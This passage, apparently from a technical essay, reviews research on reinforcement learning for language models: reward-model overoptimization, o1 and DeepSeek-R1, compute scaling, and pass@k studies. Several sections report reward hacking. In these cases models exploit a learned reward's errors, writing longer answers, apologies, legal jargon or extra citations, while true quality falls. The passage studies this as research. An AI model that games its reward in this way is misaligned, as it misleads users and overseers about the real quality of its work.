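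Both shared Karpathy's concern about the reward, but neither argued that RLHF is weak in his sense. Goldberg saw automatic scoring as the hard part and proposed using a language model to compare each response with a human-written one. That model is still a learned judge, but its task is easier than predicting which response people would like.

### How long a reward model stays useful

Gao, Schulman and Hilton at OpenAI had tested the claim about early stopping two years before Karpathy's post, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They needed a true reward for comparison, but constant human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels. They then trained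 language models against the smaller reward models and tracked the score from the large one, which they called the gold reward.

The gold reward rose and then fell. With $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ as the distance from the starting model, the curve that fitted the RL runs was

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that depend on the reward model. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at

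$$d^*=e^{\alpha/\beta-1},\qquad R(d^*)=\beta d^*.$$

At about 2.7 times the distance of the peak, the formula gives a gold reward of zero, so the model is no better than before RL, even though the smaller reward model's score has kept rising. (The formula is an empirical fit. It can't be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.)

Gao and colleagues also found this decline without RL, using best-of-n sampling, which takes the highest-scoring of $n$ responses and leaves the language model unchanged. The gold reward followed $d(\alpha-\beta d)$, which rises and then falls. They chose this form using data up to $n=1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted the results up to $n=60{,}000$.

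Ordinary noise can't explain the peak. If the reward model's score were the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for a high score would select partly for true reward and partly for noise, in proportion to their variances. The true reward would then rise more slowly than the score, but it would never fall. With equal variances, it would rise half as much as the score.

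For the true reward to fall, the reward model's errors must get worse as the language model moves away from its starting point. Gao and colleagues give the example of length. If longer answers are better throughout the reward model's training data, it may learn to always score longer answers higher, and the language model will eventually write answers far longer than any in the data. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that accidentally learned to give high scores to apologies.

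An example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows how the reweighting formula can produce both the rise and the fall in average quality. A model gives one of three answers, with probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2%. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but a spurious feature causes the reward model to score the third answer highest and the first answer second. Before training, average quality is 0.74. Light optimisation raises it, mostly by moving probability from the second answer to the first. Strong optimisation moves nearly all the probability to the third answer, and average quality falls to 0.4.

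The reward model affects how soon the peak comes. In the RL runs, larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$ and about the same $\alpha$. The peak is very sensitive to $\beta$. If $\alpha$ is three times $\beta$, cutting $\beta$ by a quarter doubles the gold reward at the peak. Training the reward model on more comparisons also helped, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 learned almost nothing. The size of the language model mattered less, since versions with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance. Here too, a KL penalty raised the gold reward no more than stopping early did, although the researchers warned that this result might depend on their settings.

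These experiments support Karpathy's second reason, that training exploits the reward model's mistakes, but they don't test his first. The gold reward stands in for human judges, so the study measures how far the reward model departs from their judgments but not whether what they approve is correct. Gao and colleagues call this omission their main limitation.

### Attempts to move the peak

Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied DPO and similar methods, using win rates judged by GPT-4 as a stand-in for the true reward. The same curve fitted the results, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence.

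Collecting more comparisons helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, modelled post-training as choosing among responses whose true rewards are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the average gain cannot exceed roughly

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(pM)\}},$$

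where $p$ is the chance that a given response is a candidate answer to a given prompt. The square root comes from a property of the normal distribution. The best of $n$ draws lies about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$ above the mean, and always choosing it costs about $\log n$ nats of divergence. According to Aouad and colleagues, their bounds explain why the gold reward measured by Gao and colleagues at first grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence.

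The second term in the minimum means that doubling the highest possible gain requires quadrupling the logarithm. If $p=1$, someone with 10,000 comparisons would need $10^{16}$ to double it. Aouad and colleagues checked the formula using a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people, up to 300,000 comparisons, and smaller reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The formula accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation, but they tested it with best-of-n sampling and direct reweighting, not RL training.

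Developers can also collect fresh comparisons from the partly trained model and train a new reward model. Gao and colleagues analysed this assuming that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round and that distances add up. With $k$ rounds the curve becomes $d(\alpha-\beta\log(d/k))$, whose peak is $k$ times as far away and $k$ times as high. Taken literally, this means developers could keep improving the model as long as they kept retraining the reward model. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found in simulations that overoptimisation shrank from round to round but never disappeared, and that improvements began to level off after three rounds. This resembles Karpathy's description of patching a reward model only for new mistakes to turn up in the next run.

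More recent work tries to improve these repairs to the reward model. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* updates the reward model using the language model's internal states, which differ when the language model is exploiting the reward. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) predicts, before training, how a repair will change the language model's behaviour. These methods could let RLHF run for longer, but they don't give it a true reward.

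Performance can still peak very early when the proxy reward is bad. *Better Call Reward* (2026) used GRPO to train a model on legal reasoning. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, the proxy reward rose while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. On a larger set of 320 questions, the final model was 43 percentage points less accurate than the starting model, though it cited more sources and used more legal jargon. GRPO with a correctness check is a standard way to train reasoning models, so using GRPO was not enough by itself to prevent the decline.

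### Where the two views part

RLHF experiments can't distinguish between the two views, since both predict limited gains. Aouad and colleagues bound the gain by the smaller of two terms. One depends on how much information the comparisons give about the true reward, and the other on how far the model moves from its starting point. If the first term is smaller, the experiment doesn't show what the model could have learned from a better reward.

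With a perfect checker, the comparisons would no longer limit training, and Karpathy would expect large gains. A defender of reweighting would expect training to make the model's occasional successes reliable and then stall, because the model has to write a correct answer before the checker can reward it. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Planning in LLMs: Insights from AlphaGo* asks of any such scheme "where does improvement come from?" and suggests that it may only be extracting what the model already knows implicitly.

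AlphaGo doesn't settle this, because it had another advantage besides a true reward. A program that plays an equally strong opponent wins about half its games however good it becomes, so it always has both wins and losses to learn from. To repeat AlphaGo's success with a language model, developers would need a perfect checker and a steady supply of tasks that the model sometimes solves. Karpathy says little about this in his post, but The Decoder's *AI researcher Andrej Karpathy says he's bearish on reinforcement learning* reports that in 2025 he named building a large and varied set of environments as the main challenge.

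The views differ most clearly on what should happen in a long run with true rewards.

| | If the reward was the obstacle | If the pretrained model is the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Success on one attempt | Keeps rising as long as there are suitable tasks | Rises until occasional successes are reliable, then levels off |
| Coverage over many attempts | Grows | Stays about the same or shrinks |
| What would help most | Better rewards and more environments | Better pretraining or exploration |

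Karpathy doesn't discuss coverage, so that prediction is an inference from his AlphaGo example. The prediction matters because a higher success rate on one attempt is compatible with both views. By August 2024, the best evidence that the pretrained model was the limiting factor was the early levelling-off that Havrilla and colleagues had seen with true rewards, but their runs were much smaller than Karpathy had in mind.

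### What later evidence could contradict

Karpathy's argument contains four claims, and each could turn out to be wrong separately.

1. RLHF cannot run for long. The studies above support this for a fixed reward model, with the qualification that "long" depends on the reward model's size and data. A counterexample would be a long run in which true quality kept improving along with the score.

2. By August 2024, nobody had demonstrated large-scale RL on a language model in an open domain. Only an earlier public demonstration could refute this. Unpublished work inside a company would not, and neither would small experiments on word problems.

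3. True rewards would bring large gains. The cleanest test changes the reward and keeps the starting model, the tasks and the amount of training the same. A strong new reasoning model is weaker evidence, because its developers may have changed all of these at once.

4. The main obstacle is getting such rewards for open-ended tasks. This would be wrong if models stopped improving even where good rewards were available. It would also be wrong if training on checkable tasks, such as mathematics, made models much better at open-ended ones, since developers could then do without a true reward for a joke or a summary.

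## What o1, DeepSeek-R1 and larger training runs showed

OpenAI announced o1 in *Learning to reason with LLMs* on 12 September 2024, about a month after Karpathy's post. The company credited large-scale RL with improving the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. It compared o1 and an early version, o1-preview, with GPT-4o, its main chat model at the time.

| | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
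|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, one attempt | 9.3% | 44.6% | 74.4% |
| AIME 2024, majority vote of 64 | 13.4% | 56.7% | 83.3% |
| MATH, one attempt | 60.3% | 85.5% | 94.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science), one attempt | 50.6% | 73.3% | 77.3% |
| Codeforces (competitive programming), rating | 808 | 1,258 | 1,673 |

OpenAI also gives GPT-4o's AIME score as 12% elsewhere in the post, but the discrepancy is small next to o1's 74%. A majority vote over 64 answers raised GPT-4o's score by only four points, so giving it more attempts would not have closed the gap.

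People strongly preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o for data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not for some writing tasks. This fits Karpathy's expectation that RL would work best where success is clearly defined.

OpenAI also plotted o1's AIME accuracy against the compute used for training and, separately, the compute used for answering. Accuracy rises smoothly in both plots, which use a logarithmic scale for compute. On such a scale, a straight line means each doubling of compute adds the same number of percentage points. The training plot contradicted the impression left by Havrilla and colleagues, whose runs had stopped improving early.

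However, nobody outside OpenAI could tell how much of the difference between o1 and GPT-4o came from RL. OpenAI did not disclose o1's base model, rewards, training problems, number of steps or amount of compute, and it withheld the raw chains of thought.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek's R1-Zero is a cleaner test because the company applied RL directly to a base model and reported scores from the start and end of training. The base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, has 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek used a short template to instruct the model to write its reasoning and then its answer, without suggesting how to reason.

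Accuracy on AIME 2024 began at 15.6%. The January 2025 version of *DeepSeek-R1* reported 71.0% after training, and the version that followed its publication in *Nature* reports 77.9%. On a 15-question exam, 77.9% is between eleven and twelve correct answers, up from between two and three. Some of the early gain may have come from learning to follow the template, but this can't account for much of it. On MATH, accuracy on the hardest of five difficulty levels rose from about 55% to 90%, while accuracy on the three easiest quickly reached 90% to 95% and stayed there. DeepSeek's attempt a year earlier, with a much smaller model, had raised overall MATH accuracy by five points.

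The run took 512 H800 graphics processors about 198 hours, or 101,000 GPU-hours. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts this at 3.75% of the compute DeepSeek spent on pretraining. An amount of RL that was modest relative to pretraining had greatly changed one-attempt accuracy.

The result is still consistent with reweighting. The odds of success, averaged over the exam, rose by a factor of about 19, far less than the KL-penalised optimum would permit at R1-Zero's settings. The average also doesn't show what happened on problems that the base model almost never solved, which matter most for coverage.

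### Longer responses and the "aha moment"

R1-Zero's responses grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands during training, although DeepSeek did not reward length. The model increasingly checked its steps, went back over mistakes and tried other approaches. Partway through training, while solving an equation with nested square roots, it wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and started again. DeepSeek presented the episode as evidence that a model with the right incentives can develop advanced strategies by itself.

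To measure the change, DeepSeek counted ten words that suggest reflection, including "wait", "mistake" and "verify". Their number rose five- to sevenfold, but this is weaker evidence of reflection than the size of the increase suggests, because responses also became much longer and the list includes ordinary words such as "but" and "however". The use of "wait" is better evidence. It was nearly absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000. However, at step 8,200 DeepSeek also doubled the maximum response length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, after which both length and accuracy jumped. The higher limit may therefore have contributed as much to the late surge as any sudden discovery.

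In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) challenged the idea that reflection had emerged during RL. They sampled from DeepSeek-V3-Base before any RL and found similar "aha" passages. They also identified a reason GRPO lengthens responses whether or not the extra text helps. The original algorithm averages the loss over the tokens of each response, so if one wrong response has 1,000 tokens and another has 10,000, each token of the longer one is penalized only a tenth as much. Training therefore discourages long wrong responses less than short ones, and growing length is not by itself evidence of better reasoning.

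DeepSeek later described a likely source of the behaviour in the supplement to its *Nature* article, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). It says the pretraining text contained a good deal of mathematical and programming work, including reasoning traces. Some of the web pages also contained answers from OpenAI models, though DeepSeek says it did not include them deliberately. It concludes that the base model could already produce plausible candidate solutions, and that RL could pick out and improve the good ones. This is close to the reweighting view, which many people thought R1 had refuted. DeepSeek also toned down its human-like descriptions of the model in response to peer review, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

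But contamination with reasoning models' output cannot be the whole explanation. DeepSeek also used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2-Math-7B, a model released in August 2024, before o1. After about 10,000 updates it scored 22.3% on AIME 2024 and 18.1% on AIME 2025, against 7.9% and 4.6% for the standard fine-tuned version. The 2025 exam was held after the base model's release, so its questions cannot have been in the pretraining data. The comparison would be stronger if DeepSeek had also reported the base model's scores.

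In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) tested whether such habits affect how much a model gains from RL. They gave two small base models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, the same RL training on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. Qwen, which already verified its work and backtracked before training, improved far more than Llama, which rarely did either. When they fine-tuned Llama on examples of these behaviours before RL, it reached Qwen's level, even if the solutions in the examples were wrong. Llama had lacked a way of searching for answers, and RL could improve its results once it had one.

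The "aha moment" therefore isn't good evidence that RL invents new kinds of reasoning. The critics have shown that the components of this behaviour were present before RL, which supports the reweighting view. But making the behaviour common and applying it effectively to hard problems raised AIME scores by some 60 points, so these findings don't support the further claim that RL can do little.

### Why R1 needed supervised stages

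R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, and the model followed instructions badly. DeepSeek therefore started again from the base model and built R1 through alternating stages of fine-tuning and RL.

The first stage used thousands of worked examples. DeepSeek sampled solutions from R1-Zero, kept the correct and readable ones, and had people and another language model rewrite them in a more natural style. It then ran RL on reasoning tasks, fine-tuned on a broader mixture that included writing and factual questions, and finished with another round of RL on all kinds of prompts.

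| | R1-Zero | After first fine-tuning | After reasoning RL | After second fine-tuning | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 59.0% | 74.0% | 78.1% | 79.8% |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6% | 71.7% | 72.0% | 78.1% | 83.3% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (win rate on general requests) | 24.7% | 50.1% | 55.8% | 62.1% | 87.6% |
| Codeforces rating | 1,444 | 1,534 | 1,687 | 1,746 | 2,029 |

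The first round of fine-tuning made the model much better at following instructions and much worse at competition mathematics. RL then recovered most of the loss in mathematics. The final R1 was less than two points ahead of R1-Zero on AIME but far ahead on general requests and coding. The extra stages therefore improved more than the model's style, but they did not produce its mathematical ability, and even their reasoning examples came from a model that DeepSeek had trained with RL alone.

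R1's conversational voice was a deliberate product choice. DeepSeek wanted the model to reason in the first person because users find that more engaging, whereas R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid first-person pronouns. DeepSeek warns that the vivid style may lead users to trust the model too much and does not mean it has acquired human-like intelligence.

The last stage also used reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness, and with them DeepSeek ran into the problem Karpathy had described. In one experiment, the helpfulness score kept rising while performance on Codeforces fell. Where no reliable reward was available, the company limited RL to a few hundred steps.

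### What changed after early 2024

Havrilla and colleagues had also used true rewards, so those rewards alone do not explain why these runs succeeded. The RLHF Book lists earlier projects that used them too, such as STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner, 2022) and TRICE (2023), which trained models to write out their reasoning, with correct answers as feedback. These projects either did not scale as far as R1 or gave up general performance to improve at mathematics or coding.

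The choice of algorithm does not look decisive either. DeepSeek compared GRPO with PPO on MATH, using a 16-billion-parameter model. PPO did considerably worse at its usual setting but came close to GRPO after tuning. The KL penalty is one difference that could have mattered for reasoning. PPO usually applies it at every token, so long responses accumulate more of it, which may discourage a model from writing longer working. But expert iteration, which has no such penalty, also levelled off in the Havrilla experiments.

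The strongest evidence suggests that RL's success depended on the base model. Before R1, DeepSeek tried RL on models with 7 and 16 billion parameters, and neither improved meaningfully on AIME. Their responses grew longer but became repetitive. Models with 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters then improved substantially. The RLHF Book notes that, according to several accounts, reasoning training only became viable with leading models from about 2024 onwards. Size was probably not the only factor, since Qwen2-Math-7B did improve. What a model learned in pretraining also seems to matter, as the contrast between Qwen and Llama on Countdown suggests.

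DeepSeek found a limit to RL even at 32 billion parameters. It trained Qwen2.5-32B with RL for more than 10,000 steps and reached 47.0% on AIME 2024. Fine-tuning the same base model on R1's responses, without RL, gave 72.6%. The smaller model could evidently represent much better reasoning than RL had produced. This counts against the view that a good reward is enough, and it fits the diagnosis of limited exploration.

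Longer responses help a capable model. On a set of competition problems, GPT-4o wrote 711 tokens on average, roughly a tenth as many as R1, and solved far fewer of them. Sampling GPT-4o several times used more tokens in total than a single R1 response but barely helped, because the model could not use one attempt to build on or correct another. Yet DeepSeek's failed small models also wrote longer responses. Length helps only if the model can make use of it, so it is better seen as part of how the gains arise than as an independent cause.

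R1-Zero also trained for much longer than the Havrilla runs. By step 117 of 10,400, it had generated as many responses as those runs needed to level off, and it would have looked much less impressive if DeepSeek had stopped there. But nobody showed that the Havrilla runs would have started improving again with more steps.

Harder problems may also have contributed, though the evidence for this is less direct. DeepSeek trained on mathematics questions ranging from regional contests to international Olympiads, along with programming, science and logic problems, whereas Havrilla and colleagues used school word problems. Under GRPO, a model learns nothing more from a problem once it solves it on every attempt, so easy problems quickly stop being useful. This is consistent with the early plateau on the easier levels of MATH and the continued progress on the hardest. However, neither project isolated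 the effect by training the same model for the same time on easy and hard problems.

According to DeepSeek, RL needs hard questions, a reliable checker, enough compute, and a base model that already has the potential to reason. Its failures with small models support the last requirement better than its experiments support the other three.

### How gains grow with compute

If RL keeps working as developers spend more on it, it matters how fast and how far. Khatri and colleagues investigated this in October 2025 with experiments that took more than 400,000 GPU-hours in total. Most used a model with 8 billion parameters and a set of 53,000 mathematics problems, of which they held out 1,000 for testing. They described a run's average success rate $R$ after an amount of compute $C$ with

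$$R - R_0 = (A-R_0)\,\frac{1}{1+(C_{\mathrm{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

$R_0$ is the starting success rate, $A$ the ceiling, and $C_{\mathrm{mid}}$ the compute at which the run has made half its eventual gain. The exponent $B$ sets how steep the rise is. With $B=1$, a run has made 9% of its gain at a tenth of $C_{\mathrm{mid}}$ and 91% at ten times $C_{\mathrm{mid}}$. The success rate follows an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, when plotted against the logarithm of compute.

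The formula becomes easier to interpret if $f$ stands for the fraction of the eventual gain made so far. Rearranging gives

$$\frac{f}{1-f}=\left(\frac{C}{C_{\mathrm{mid}}}\right)^B,$$

so every doubling of compute multiplies these odds by $2^B$. Around the middle of the curve this looks like a straight line on a logarithmic axis. The steady rise that OpenAI plotted for o1 could therefore be the middle of an S-shaped curve, and a plot that ends there can't reveal how close the ceiling is.

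Khatri and colleagues tested their formula by running the 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 GPU-hours. They fitted the curve to the first half of the run, and it closely predicted the second half. A larger model, run for about 50,000 GPU-hours, also behaved as predicted from its first 16,000. This is a success, but extrapolating by a factor of two or three is a modest test. The fits also leave out the first 1,500 GPU-hours, where the curve works less well.

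The ceiling depended on the training method. Several popular recipes levelled off at different heights, and the researchers' own, ScaleRL, reached the highest, a 61% success rate on the held-out problems. More precise arithmetic in the model's final layer removed small mismatches between the probabilities calculated when sampling responses and when updating the model, and raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%. Some recipes that looked better early on ended up worse. The order of the problems and a penalty on length mostly affected how fast a run approached its ceiling. An early plateau in one set of experiments is therefore weak evidence for a general limit on RL, because a seemingly minor technical flaw can lower the plateau.

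But there was a ceiling in every case, and the larger model's was substantially higher. This is roughly what one would expect if the pretrained model were the bottleneck. The result isn't conclusive, because the formula assumes a fixed model and fixed training data, and more compute here meant more passes over the same problems. Karpathy's argument depends on gains continuing as the supply of suitable tasks grows, which these runs did not test.

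Smooth scaling doesn't show that a model is acquiring new abilities, either. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) derived both S-shaped and straight-line curves as approximations in a mathematical model where RL changes how often a language model chooses each strategy from a fixed library. They based this mathematical model partly on responses to 240 questions, each answered 16 times before and 16 times after RL on mathematics. The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7% of the trained model's responses followed a strategy that did not appear among the base model's responses to the same question. Those strategies weren't necessarily new, because a strategy that the base model uses 5% of the time will be missing from 16 responses about 44% of the time. How well the fitted curves predicted later performance varied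 with the training data and the subject of the test.

### Where developers spend their compute

Companies have increased RL compute far beyond the amount used for R1-Zero. OpenAI used more than ten times as much for o3 as for o1, and Khatri and colleagues describe a similar increase from xAI's Grok-3 to Grok-4.

A chart in the slides for a talk that Lambert dates to November 2026 shows estimates of how OpenAI and Anthropic divided all their compute, taken together. In the chart, pretraining's share falls from 67% in the first quarter of 2024 to 7% in the last quarter of 2026, while the share for post-training and RL rises from 5% to 55%. Lambert credits the chart to the research firm SemiAnalysis, by way of the news site OfficeChai. The figures are an outside firm's estimates, not numbers the two companies reported. The slide labels the later quarters as estimates, and the final quarter was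 still under way on the date of the talk.

*Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*, an independent estimate from Epoch AI, puts OpenAI's split between R&D and serving users at about half and half in 2025, with a larger share for R&D in 2024. This roughly matches the direction of the SemiAnalysis chart, where the combined share of pretraining and post-training falls from 72% to 62%. But Epoch's figures cover only one of the companies and don't separate pretraining from RL, which is the split that matters here.

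Pretraining can grow even as its share of compute falls. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity grew about 17-fold from 2023 to 2025. If total compute grew that much, 7% of the new total would be nearly twice as much as 67% of the old one.

The money spent on RL also doesn't measure what models learn from it. RL has become expensive partly because the tasks are longer. Lambert reports that on one day of a production run at Microsoft AI, a typical attempt took 7 minutes for mathematics and science but 93 minutes, with 249 turns, for software engineering. Using language models to grade responses and monitoring the models' reasoning also take compute. If the estimates are roughly right, leading developers think RL is worth more than half of their compute, whereas in early 2024 they gave all of post-training a twentieth.

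### Why frontier results can't be credited to RL alone

OpenAI's models offer the best case for attributing recent progress to RL. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* claims that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all use the same base model, GPT-4o, so 18 months of improvement came only from post-training and more RL. If so, comparing GPT-4o with o1 is much closer to a before-and-after test of RL than OpenAI's announcement suggested. But post-training includes fine-tuning as well as RL, and the claim comes from outside analysts.

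The mathematics scores of frontier models in late 2026 are even harder to interpret. SemiAnalysis reports that Anthropic, xAI and especially Google also made significant gains from larger pretraining, and that OpenAI has since fixed its pretraining problems. A higher score may reflect a better base model, more RL, or RL that works better because the base model improved. Giving a model more time to think before it answers also raises scores, as OpenAI's second plot for o1 showed.

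Changes in post-training have made RL's contribution even harder to isolate. Lambert describes a common recipe of 2026 in which developers train several specialist models, each with its own fine-tuning and RL, and then distil them into a single model. The final model learns from the specialists' judgements of its own responses, so part of what the specialists learned through RL reaches it through distillation. To separate these contributions, one would need to test the base model, the specialists and the finished model with the same amount of thinking time.

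## Whether trained models solve problems their base models cannot

The gains of o1 and R1 on a single attempt could come from new abilities or from reweighting answers the base model could already produce. A better test is pass@k with a large k, which measures the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. In April 2025 Yue and colleagues measured this for a wide range of open models and found that, given enough attempts, the base models solved more problems than their RL-trained versions. DeepSeekMath had reported a year earlier that reinforcement learning did not improve pass@k, but only for one tuned model on two benchmarks.

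### Curves that cross

For mathematics, Yue and colleagues took Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. They compared each with a version that SimpleRL-Zoo had trained with GRPO on GSM8K and MATH problems, rewarding only correct answers. They also included Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, two RL models with strong AIME scores. For programming and mathematics with images, they started with models that were already fine-tuned, because public projects had found RL on raw base models unstable in those areas.

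Both models in each pair received the same prompts, without worked examples. They typically made 128 to 1,024 attempts per problem. Each response could be up to 16,384 tokens long and was sampled at a temperature of 0.6. At each step, the sampler also excluded the least likely tokens, which together held roughly 5% of the probability, so the models could not produce some responses they would otherwise have written very rarely.

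With one attempt per problem, the RL models clearly outperformed their base models, but the base models overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems with a good deal of physics, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9% at 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, Oat-Zero and DAPO-32B began nearly 30 points ahead of their base models but fell behind as the number of attempts grew.

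The 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME problems at least once. Its RL version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In one stretch of about 50 programming problems, an RL-trained model solved one problem that its base model didn't, but missed four that its base model solved.

Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition problems, using PPO, GRPO, DAPO and three other methods, to see whether the choice of algorithm mattered. On 821 held-out problems, pass@1 rose from 10% to between 24% and 28%. Pass@256 was between 67.0% and 69.7% for the six methods, compared with 69.1% for the base model, so RL had hardly changed coverage at this stage. Coverage fell when the GRPO run continued.

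| | Base model | Step 150 | Step 300 | Step 450 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training problems, pass@1 | 9.9% | 26.1% | 33.6% | 42.5% |
| Training problems, pass@256 | 67.2% | 66.3% | 65.3% | 64.3% |
| Held-out problems, pass@1 | 10.2% | 25.1% | 27.1% | 28.3% |
| Held-out problems, pass@256 | 69.1% | 68.3% | 66.6% | 63.9% |

After step 150, pass@1 rose by another 16 points on the training problems but by only 3 on held-out problems. At 128 problems per step, 450 steps amount to about 29 passes over the same 2,000 problems, so the model was probably learning those problems more than mathematics. Some of the lost coverage may come from this repetition, and a run that kept adding new problems might lose less.

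Several remedies did not restore the base model's coverage. Sampling 32 responses per problem during training instead of 8 helped a little. Raising the trained model's temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's also helped a little, so low variety explains only part of the gap. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001, which is meant to keep the model close to where it started, left pass@1 about the same but surprisingly made pass@128 much worse.

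Distillation behaved differently. A version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B fine-tuned on R1's responses beat its base model at every number of attempts.

### Whether the reasoning was already there

Yue and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion than the curves alone would support, namely that every reasoning path of the trained models already exists in their base models. For this they measured perplexity. If a model gives a response of $T$ tokens the probability $\pi(y|x)$, the perplexity is

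$$\pi(y|x)^{-1/T}.$$

Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so a low value means the model predicts the text well. The test compared 16 responses from the 7-billion-parameter base model with 16 from its RL version on each of two AIME problems. Under the base model, the RL version's responses had about the same perplexity as the lower-perplexity responses from the base model itself.

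Two problems are a very small sample, and perplexity is also poorly suited to this question because it averages over tokens. Suppose a 1,000-token solution depends on one unusual step that the trained model is nearly certain to take, but to which the base model gives a probability of one in a million. That step makes the base model a million times less likely to produce the solution, yet it raises the perplexity by only 1.4%. The test shows that the RL model's text is generally likely under the base model, but it can't show that the base model would ever take the decisive step.

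The study is also limited in scale. Its largest models had 32 billion parameters and its own longest training run took 450 steps, compared with 671 billion parameters and 10,400 steps for R1-Zero. The researchers leave open whether larger-scale RL would eventually overtake the base model. Their results cover public training recipes up to early 2025, and nobody outside OpenAI could run the same comparison on o1.

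### What a success or a failure proves

Lucky guesses on AIME become a serious problem when a model gets many attempts. Random guessing finds a given answer within 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time, so it would be expected to "solve" 19 of the 30 problems. The RL version of Qwen2.5-7B also solved 19. Real models don't guess uniformly and tend to repeat the same wrong answers, so lucky hits are probably rarer than this. But a raw count of solved AIME problems is still weak evidence unless somebody checks the reasoning.

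Failures are hard to interpret too. A model with success rate $p$ fails $k$ independent attempts with probability $(1-p)^k$. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, turn this into an upper bound. After $k$ failures and no success, one can say with 95% confidence only that

$$p \le 1-0.05^{1/k}.$$

| Attempts | Chance that blind guessing finds an AIME answer | Upper bound on the success rate after no successes |
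|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.6% | 17% |
| 256 | 23% | 1.2% |
| 1,024 | 64% | 0.29% |
| 16,384 | over 99.99% | 0.018% |

The more attempts a model gets at a problem, the stronger the evidence that it can't solve the problem if every attempt fails. But on AIME, where every answer is an integer from 0 to 999, more attempts also make a correct answer weaker evidence of ability, because the model is more likely to reach it by guessing. Programming problems mostly avoid this trade-off, since a working program is much harder to guess. The programming results in which base models overtake trained models as attempts increase are therefore better evidence than the same pattern on AIME.

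Yue and colleagues read the models' reasoning by hand for the hardest problems that each model had solved, those with a success rate below 5%. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the RL model for 23 of 25. For AIME 2024, they first removed problems that the base model could occasionally answer without any reasoning, which left 18. Among the hardest of these, the base model had a sound solution for 5 of 6, leaving aside one ambiguous case, and the RL model for 4 of 6. So each model solved some problems without sound reasoning, but this was no more common for the base model than for the RL model. With only six AIME problems per model, the check could easily have missed a moderate difference.

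In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) used their own measure, CoT-Pass@K, which counts a problem as solved only if at least one of $K$ responses has both a correct answer and a correct chain of thought. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-32B, allowing up to 1,024 attempts per problem. There were too many solutions to read by hand, so they had a small reasoning model judge each one several times and checked some of its verdicts on the hardest problems themselves.

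Wen and colleagues saw the base model catch up with ordinary pass@k, as Yue and colleagues had. With the stricter measure, the RL model stayed ahead at every number of attempts on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. The 2025 result matters more because the exam came out after the base model's training data ended. RL had much less effect on MATH and AMC, an easier competition, where the base model soon found valid solutions too. It brought no improvement on Minerva. Wen and colleagues suggest that DAPO's training set, which contained only mathematics problems with whole-number answers, was too different from Minerva's physics questions.

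These findings are partly compatible. A base model can reach most of its correct answers to a hard problem through bad reasoning and still pass both the hand check and CoT-Pass@K, which require only one correct answer with sound reasoning. But for a gap to remain at 1,024 attempts, the judge must have rejected all of the base model's solutions to some problems. The judge's standard may have contributed to this. Reasoning had to be both accurate and complete, so a base model that skips steps could fail where a reasoning model that writes out every step would pass. Wen and colleagues used several voting rules to reduce the judge's mistakes, which helps with random errors but not with a consistent preference for one style.

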